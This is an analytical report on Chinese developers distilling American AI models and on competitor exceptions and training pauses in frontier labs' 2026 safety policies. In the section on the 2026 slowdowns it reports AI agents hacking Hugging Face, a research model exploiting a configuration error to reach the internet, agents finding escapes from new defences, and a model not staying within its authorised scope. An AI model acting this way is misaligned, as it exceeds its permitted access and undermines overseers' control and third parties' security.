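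- Alibaba: more than 151 million between May and July
- Moonshot: more than 23 million between May and July
- DeepSeek: more than 12.1 million in 14 days of July
- Zhipu: more than 3.4 million in June and July

The increase may reflect more copying, better detection or both. The exchanges are also not necessarily all training data. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. Those exchanges would have served customers, whether or not the companies also trained on them.

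### What outsiders can check

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic published these conclusions but not the records behind them, so readers can judge the method but cannot repeat the count.

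Other evidence of copying doesn't depend on Anthropic. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They describe researchers using American models to produce answers and code for training Chinese ones, and companies writing software to automate the work. The people who wrote these documents had no reason to help American companies. But the documents mostly concern smaller models for industry, so they show that the practice is widespread in China without confirming what any one frontier developer did.

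American officials have supported the companies' complaints, in varying detail. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese developers that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. In July, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, but he did not explain how the government knew (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

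The release dates limit how much Moonshot could have used Fable to train Kimi K3, even if Kratsios's accusation is true. Anthropic released Fable in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so Moonshot had at most two months to use Fable's answers. That is enough time to influence the last stages of training, but hardly enough to build a large model from scratch. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models for longer.

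Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. In The Business Times's account of this reply, Moonshot disputes how much it gained from copying but doesn't say whether it copied. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that Moonshot was still distilling, and had turned to Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. Chinese officials, who met American officials in Chengdu in July, defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no specific commitment.

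The evidence that Chinese developers copied American models is strong, as Toner told the Senate. But Anthropic's own statements are still the only evidence for its exact counts. It could let an independent examiner confirm them by reviewing the logs in confidence, as companies do in American dumping cases.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and the American developers mainly accuse the copiers of breaking a contract. Johnson adds that the American developers built their own models largely on other people's writing, and that critics are suing them for taking it without consent or payment. This may make their complaint hypocritical, but neither point affects whether the copying took place or how much it helped.

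### How much the copied answers were worth

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, made the best-known estimate of how much the three companies obtained. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, he assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Moonshot and MiniMax together had about 16.4 million exchanges, which gives roughly 150 billion to 400 billion tokens.

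CNAS compares the total with the data that DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. The table makes the same comparison for each company, using Lambert's assumption.

| Developer | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 20 to 51 times as much |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 5 to 13 times as much |
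| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times as much |

CNAS wrote that the total would exceed R1's data "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three companies. An equal division would give each company about 8 to 21 times R1's data, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The actual division was very unequal, and DeepSeek obtained less data than its own earlier dataset contained.

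Lambert thought the amount MiniMax and Moonshot obtained could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks. He called DeepSeek's share negligible and guessed that a small team had been experimenting. "Negligible" may be a little too strong. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to transfer much of R1's ability to another model, and the top of DeepSeek's range comes close to that. But DeepSeek used some of its exchanges to have Claude grade answers, and a grade can be much shorter than 10,000 tokens.

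His estimate also dates from February. Anthropic later attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek, which would contain 121 billion to 303 billion tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. That amount is no longer negligible, even allowing for requests that DeepSeek only passed on for its customers.

#### The case for a large benefit

CNAS infers that copying helps the companies a lot, mainly from their behaviour. They put a lot of effort into copying while competing in a harsh market, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if copying did not help them. CNAS adds that Chinese engineers have described the practice as widespread, and that China has few firms like Scale AI, which sell training data made by experts. It concludes that Chinese developers may depend on copied data instead.

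The companies' behaviour is weak evidence that copying benefits them greatly, because copying is cheap. Exame gives a price of $50 per million tokens for text written by Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model. Even at that price, the 400 billion tokens at the top of Lambert's range would cost $20 million. By the same method, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost at most $189 million, compared with the more than $53 billion it plans to invest in AI over three years. The companies also risked sanctions and the loss of their accounts, but their behaviour shows only that they expected the benefit to outweigh the expense and the risks. That benefit could be a few weeks saved on one project.

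Interconnected, a blog whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers, agrees that they copy because they lack good data. One team had tried Chinese data suppliers and found their work poor. But the blogger thinks China could quickly build a data industry if developers could no longer copy, so they would be set back only temporarily. He also argued that developers inside large technology companies, such as Alibaba, needed copied data less because they could use data from their parent companies' other businesses. Anthropic's September report attributes the largest copying campaign it describes to Alibaba, which makes this argument less convincing.

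#### The limits of copying

Epoch's analysis begins with Chinese developers' shortage of compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch asked whether developers with so little could keep up by inventing better methods, imitating others' methods, or training on stronger models' answers. It expected inventing and imitating methods to give them little relative advantage, because richer developers can do both, but training on stronger models' answers helps poorer developers more.

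Its evidence includes models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97.3%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 33.8% on a test of difficult science questions, while R1 scored 71.5%. A small model can therefore learn only part of what a large one can do. Distilled models may also do better on the tests their developers aimed at than on other tasks.

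Epoch tentatively concludes that copying could reduce the compute a developer needs several times over, but probably not tenfold. If it reduced the need by a factor of four, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute could do as much as if it had two fifths. The Institute for Progress figures in the discussion of China's lag imply a similar reduction. The Institute thinks distillation saves half as much time as the lead it attributes to a sixteenfold gap in compute. A sixteenfold gap is four doublings, so half the lead corresponds to two doublings, or a factor of four. Both estimates are rough, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring.

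Lambert gives a technical reason to expect limits on how much copying can help. Developers now improve their best models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its own successes and failures. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, which use most of the computing power in this kind of training. He also reports that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the weaker one worse. He therefore did not consider copying a crucial factor in Chinese developers' achievements.

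Two witnesses before Congress took a similar view in April. Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said copying clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they are so close behind. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said copying does not fully explain their progress and pointed to research that American specialists recognise as original. Both views are compatible with Epoch's estimate, because a severalfold saving would be very valuable but a developer would still need skilled researchers and a great deal of compute.

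### The experiment nobody can run

To measure the gain directly, researchers would train the same model twice, once with the copied data and once without:

**Gain from copying = score with the copied data − score without it**

CNAS explains that outsiders can't do this without the Chinese developer's original model, its private training data and the copied answers, none of which they have. Each attempt with a frontier model would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

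Even this experiment would not be quite enough, because a developer that could not copy Claude would look for other data. The second model should therefore be trained on the best substitute the developer could have obtained. Suppose a model scores 70 with Claude's answers, 67 with answers from a freely available model, and 60 with neither. Copying Claude then added three points to the score, rather than the ten suggested by a comparison with no substitute.

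Test results don't settle the matter either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science, mathematics and programming, and are further behind on tests of abstract reasoning such as ARC-AGI. CNAS concedes that this pattern fits two explanations: skills in science and programming may be easier to copy, or Chinese developers may have concentrated on them because customers pay for them.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's improved defences against copying created the nearest thing to a natural experiment. In November, The Business Times published a Reuters report that Zhipu had missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of these defences, and that Moonshot had also slowed down. If losing access to the American companies' models delayed Zhipu, that access was probably helping it. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that Chinese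 developers had long relied on copying.

This evidence comes from unnamed people, and Zhipu had other reasons to be late, including the model's size, about 3 trillion parameters. The new American limits on rented computing power took effect on 19 November and now threaten the same model. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan suggests a way to separate the two causes. He expects the defences to affect smaller, intermediate releases sooner, because those depend on post-training, and the limits on compute to affect flagship models, which need a long first stage of training. If that is right, late intermediate releases would point to the defences. So far Zhipu's record doesn't clearly fit this pattern, because it released an intermediate model, GLM-5.4, in the same month.

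Researchers could also compare developers that relied heavily on copying with those that did not, before and after the defences improved. ByteDance could go in the second group, since it is on neither Anthropic's September list nor the agencies' list. But a company missing from both lists may have copied without being caught.

### Prices and lost customers

Chinese models are cheap. According to TechCentral.ie, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. American developers have been lowering their prices too. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. The research firm Morningstar calculated that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents.

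Chinese competition probably contributed to this, but so did competition among American developers and cheaper ways of running models. When OpenAI cuts a price by 80%, Anthropic has to respond regardless of what Moonshot charges. An American developer that blames Chinese models for a price cut could support its claim with internal documents, written before the cut, that show which rival's offer it was responding to.

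#### Usage and spending

Customers have also turned to Chinese models in large numbers. Chan told Congress that Chinese models had overtaken American models in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that Alibaba's Qwen had replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models. On Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to different models, open models processed 13% of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, but not all open models are.

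A change in usage share can exaggerate lost sales. Suppose developers send 100 units of text through a platform in April, 13 to open models and 87 to closed ones. In August they send 210 units, 110 to open models and 100 to closed ones. The open models' share has risen from 13% to 52%, but the closed models also handle more text than before. Developers may be using cheap models for tasks they would not have paid closed models such as Claude to do.

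Spending on Vercel suggests that something like this happened, at least for Anthropic, which still received nearly two thirds of the money. Open models processed more than half of the text, so Anthropic's models processed less than half. Its customers therefore paid on average roughly twice as much per unit of text as everyone else, or more, even though cheaper models were available on the same platform.

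Anthropic's revenue also kept rising. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts it at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and the company took in more than that in the third quarter alone. Growth slowed in that quarter, which thezvi blames mainly on the quality of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic may have lost some business to Chinese competitors, but these figures show that Chinese models had not already taken most of it.

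Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so it cannot count Chinese developers' customers there as sales lost to copying. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that new American rules could also stop it from serving other customers linked to China.

#### Sales lost because of copying

Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen might be a loss that an American developer could document well. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen because it was fast, capable and cheap. An American developer could ask what Airbnb would otherwise have bought. Chan cited the example in April 2026, before the campaign of 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba began in May, so that campaign can't explain why Airbnb chose Qwen. However, the agencies say that Alibaba had been copying American models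 since 2024.

As with antitrust injury, a developer's losses from copying don't include customers who would have left anyway. Suppose customers who spent $1 billion a year with an American developer switch to a Chinese model. If customers responsible for $800 million of that would also have switched to a somewhat weaker Chinese model built without copying, copying cost the American developer the other $200 million a year. But if customers responsible for half of that $200 million would otherwise have moved to another American developer, copying cost each of the two developers $100 million a year.

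None of the accusers appears to have published an estimate of this kind. Anthropic reported how many exchanges it had detected, but not which customers it had lost. The evidence for lost sales is therefore much weaker than the evidence for copying. Some loss is still likely, because a model improved by copied data will win at least a few customers who would otherwise have bought an American one.

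### Subsidy, efficiency or thin margins

OpenAI describes DeepSeek as state-subsidised, implying that Chinese models are cheap because the government pays for them. They could also be cheap because Chinese developers run their models more efficiently, accept smaller profits, save on research by copying, or give models away to attract users.

The evidence for efficiency is the most specific. Chan describes models that use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computing power needed. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also changed how their models keep track of long texts, and Chinese developers store parameters in less precise formats to save memory. American developers use some of the same methods, but Chan thinks Chinese developers depend on them more because they have fewer chips.

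Open-weight models also make it possible to check for subsidies. CNAS notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot on their own cloud services. These American companies have no reason to expect a Chinese subsidy and would not want to lose money on every request. If they charge about as much as the Chinese developer does for the same model, the developer's low price probably reflects low running costs. If the developer charges far less than they do, it may be subsidized or selling at a loss.

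The test covers only the cost of running a model. A government could still have helped pay for its training, for instance through cheap loans or computing power. China does support its AI industry, and Chan mentions a new $138 billion national venture capital fund with robotics as a main target. But he also says that Chinese AI start-ups have much less capital than their American competitors, which would be surprising if the state were covering most of their costs.

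Thin margins are easier to examine for Zhipu and MiniMax than for the other developers, because both are listed and publish accounts. An official could check whether each company's revenue from customers covers the cost of serving those customers. A loss after research costs would not show that they compete unfairly, because young AI companies in both China and the United States spend heavily on research in the hope of larger sales later. Anthropic, for example, has made a net loss every year since 2021.

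Copying can lower prices by reducing research costs, but probably not by much. Epoch found that MiniMax and Zhipu used far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying had not spared them most of the work of developing a model. For example, a Chinese developer might charge $5 for what an American one sells for $10, and have to charge $6 if it paid for all its own data. Its model would still be 40% cheaper. The American developer could blame copying only for the loss of customers who switched to save 50% but would not have switched to save 40%.

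No published figures establish how much each reason contributes to the lower prices. Most customers benefit from the lower price whatever its cause. The cause matters for policy, because a government can reasonably respond to a subsidy or a breach of contract but has no good reason to punish a foreign company for being efficient.

### What the accusers asked for

Anthropic used its February report to argue for export controls. It wrote that people had wrongly taken rapid Chinese progress as evidence that the controls were failing, when this progress depended "in significant part" on American models. It added that copying on this scale requires advanced chips. The argument holds only if Chinese developers gained a lot from copying, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much they gained. Anthropic had supported the controls before it reported any copying.

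On 23 April 2026, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, which found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. It promised to help companies defend themselves and to take steps to hold the copiers accountable. Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) also describes this policy. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" where distillation became theft.

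At the same time, Congress was considering H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly extract the abilities of American models, and to consider sanctions against them. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* says the House committee on China went further in a separate report, which urged the Commerce Department to treat such copying as industrial espionage and recommended referring cases to the Justice Department.

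The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 unanimously on 22 April. The bill was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) argued in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that the government should pass it and put the accused developers on the Entity List.

Critics of the bill have focused on its standard of proof. According to the Taiwanese outlet SUN Media, they object that it relies too heavily on companies' terms of service, which vary by company and can change at any time. They want the bill to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. The bill would also create a public list of offenders, which the government could compile largely from what AI companies tell it. The critics want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation.

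That safeguard matters because the companies supplying the evidence compete with the companies they accuse. A developer needs little proof to close a customer's account, since it can generally choose whom to serve. But before a government cuts a company off from American technology, someone other than that company's competitors should check the evidence.

Toner warned senators that many ways of stopping distillation would mistakenly block legitimate customers and make American products less competitive. She preferred measures, such as sharing information about attacks, that also help against other threats. Lambert doubted that developers could prevent copying at all while they sell access to their best models, and thought that limits on chips would achieve more.

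The AI Cyber Defense Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House on 22 October, takes a milder approach. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, agree with the industry on a definition of a distillation attack and publish voluntary standards for preventing one. The House referred the bill to its science committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

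## Competitor exceptions in company safety policies, and the pauses of 2026

Developers also make claims about competitors in their own safety policies, in which they promise to test models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each let the company do less if a rival does less. A legislature can reject a company's claim about its rivals, but under these policies the company itself decides whether to accept the claim.

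OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly argue from marginal risk, the danger that one company's model adds beyond that of models others have already built. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model without safeguards, a safeguard on OpenAI's model prevents less harm. Anthropic also argues from competitive harm, saying that a developer that stopped while others continued would fall behind and lose its influence on safety.

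### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm (the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) by an existing route. It reaches "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to release a High model without sufficient safeguards, and also requires them during a Critical model's development.

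The exception covers a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own safeguards against the same danger, on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

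Because OpenAI must announce the change, this exception is easier to check than most claims of competitive harm. However, OpenAI does not define rigorous confirmation. Outsiders can test a rival's model once it is public, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3, but only the rival has good evidence about an unreleased one. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. They may ask outside experts but don't have to.

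The third condition also permits a large reduction in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's block 50%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. The only other limit would be OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk.

A rival's weak safeguards can also influence OpenAI when it does not use this exception. When the advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers which dangerous models other companies have released and how well those companies safeguard them. The three conditions do not apply to that step, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

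Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception when OpenAI introduced it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026, after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for hacking, OpenAI said it would revise the framework. OpenAI's main safety announcements since then describe stricter safeguards and do not describe any use of the exception.

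### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained this pledge. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, replaced the pledge with plans for the company and recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

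Anthropic argues in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic dropped the pledge because of a forecast, which outsiders can't check against the company's records.

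Anthropic also had a reason to change its policy that did not depend on rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

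Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- **Anthropic is ahead:** It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
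- **Competitors are careful:** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

If OpenAI can't find out what a rival is doing, its exception does not apply and its safeguards stay in place, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay if it can't find out. For example, suppose four competitors are about to build highly capable models, and only three can show that the risk is contained. Neither of Anthropic's promises would apply, though the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations its promises don't cover.

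Anthropic has more formal checks than OpenAI on arguments about rivals. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve its risk reports. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, must also approve the report. If Anthropic relies on such a comparison when the industry's overall risk is high, the report must explain how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what the company has done to encourage regulation.

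Outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the Trust asks for it. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements, but they cannot block a release.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with public models

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, has the competitor exception with the fewest conditions. When the company decides whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider the safeguards on other publicly available models. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It can also protect a model's parameters less strictly against theft if comparable public models have weaker security.

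Outsiders can check part of this reasoning, because it concerns models that people can already use. But Google DeepMind does not promise to announce when it relaxes a safeguard for this reason, or to stay more careful than the rival.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of competitors | A rival's weak safeguards can justify weaker ones | The duty to delay depends on rivals' progress and safeguards | Weak safeguards on public models can justify weaker ones |
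| Evidence about rivals | Rigorous confirmation before relaxing | Clear or strong evidence before a delay is compulsory | Comparison with public models |
| Who decides | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee | Chief executive and policy officer, plus board and Trust if the comparison is important | An internal governance body |
| Outside check | Optional | Compulsory in some cases | Where "required or appropriate" |

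None of the three companies has to show that it has lost sales or customers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind need only make a judgement about risk, and Anthropic may continue unless it has enough evidence about its competitors.

### The slowdowns of 2026

The companies' policies give them reasons not to slow down, but OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026. The government also forced one interruption.

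| Episode | Who decided | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June | Commerce Department | About 18 days for Fable 5 | All customers' access |
| OpenAI, August | OpenAI | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Some training of models intended for release |
| Anthropic, August | Anthropic | Several weeks | Higher-risk training environments |
| OpenAI, September | OpenAI | 11 days | Training and internal use of its most capable models |
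| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Missed its planned October release | Public release of one model |
| Anthropic, November | Anthropic | No end date announced | General release of new advanced models |

#### OpenAI's two halts

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company restricted research in which its models could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold then. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reports.

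OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount for either. It did estimate that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. The effect on its total computing costs depends on how much of its activity is monitored. If a developer spends $100 million on compute, and $30 million of that goes to monitored work, the monitoring adds $6 million, or 6%, to the total.

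OpenAI released its next flagship model despite the August halt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking and described stronger safeguards for its release. Selected customers began to receive the model two days later. On 7 September, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied for first place on the index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 53 points each.

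The next halt began on about 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the halt, OpenAI's own agents tested the new defences and found several ways to escape. OpenAI fixed these, so the lost time also led to better security.

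By 29 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index and its Sonnet 5.5 had scored 56, both ahead of Astra's earlier score. OpenAI's halt can't explain Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only two days after the halt began. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is a more plausible source of competitive harm, since OpenAI might have used that model to regain first place in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave it as an example of a model the company had held back, and acknowledged that the company's new safety requirements slow releases.

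OpenAI later said it had halted its work in September despite losing ground to competitors, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. The company proposed that all leading developers prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. This claim of competitive harm has a plausible mechanism but includes no estimate of the harm's size.

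The available revenue figures show no such loss. On 13 August, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $40 billion. On 29 September, Axios put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. If both figures are right and measure the same thing, revenue rose by up to 75% in under seven weeks, a period that included most of the September halt. OpenAI publishes no quarterly accounts that could confirm this.

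#### Anthropic's pauses and the suspension of Fable

On 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, along with outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It released Fable 5.1 the next day and Opus 5.5 three weeks later. In November, its Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index. The August pause did not stop the company from releasing leading models, though it may have delayed some.

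The suspension of Fable 5 is different because Anthropic did not choose it. It followed the Commerce Department's export restrictions in June and interrupted sales directly, whereas a training pause affects sales only later. At its average second-quarter rate, Anthropic took in about $2.3 billion from all its products every 18 days, the length of the suspension. If the two suspended models brought in 20% of that, and half of their customers' spending moved to other Claude models, the suspension cost Anthropic about $230 million. Both percentages are invented, but Anthropic could replace them with figures from its own sales records.

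Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter. One suggested cause was the quality of Astra, which OpenAI had released after its own training pause.

Officials may learn more from the newest pause. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No quarterly accounts yet cover the period after the announcement.

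### Why these cases are weak evidence

Both companies kept growing and releasing strong models, but this is weak evidence that slowing down does a company almost no harm, because the training halts were short and other work continued. Training also takes time to affect revenue. Customers who paid for Astra in September were buying a model that OpenAI had largely trained already, so a delay to its successor would not reduce sales until the successor was due.

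Demand was also rising fast enough that a developer could lose market share while its sales grew. If its sales grew by 50% while the market doubled, its share would fall by a quarter. It is unclear which company to use as the comparison, since OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in August. If each delayed its next model by two weeks, neither lost ground to the other, but both may have lost ground to Google or Chinese developers.

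OpenAI halted work because its models had escaped their controls, so a customer who left in September may have been reacting to those incidents rather than to the pause. The principle of non-attribution would then exclude that lost business from the cost of the pause. Companies may also be more willing to pause when they expect it to cost them little, so the cost of a voluntary pause is a poor guide to the cost of a compulsory one.

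A long pause by a single company would be a better test. Suppose a developer earns $3 billion a month and is two months ahead of its closest rival. Each month, customers who provide 5% of its revenue decide whether to renew their contracts. If the rival has the better model that month, it gets 30% of the revenue up for renewal.

| Developer's pause | Rival's pause | Time behind the rival during the pause | Monthly revenue lost by the end |
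|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | None | None | $0 |
| Six months | None | Four months | $180 million |
| Six months | First three months | One month | $45 million |
| Six months | Six months | None | $0 |

In this example, the developer loses no customers from the two-week pause because the pause uses up only part of its lead. Multiplying that result by 13 to estimate the loss from a six-month pause would still give zero, but the longer pause loses the developer $180 million a month, and the loss keeps growing until the developer catches up. The same arithmetic shows why a pause that binds every competitor can be much cheaper than one company's pause of the same length.

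Anthropic's current pause could test whether a company that pauses loses business to competitors, provided the pause lasts several months and competitors keep releasing better models. As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish its accounts, and it could also give an independent auditor its contract renewals and the reasons departing customers gave. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra complicates the comparison, so researchers would need to record when each competitor resumed its releases.
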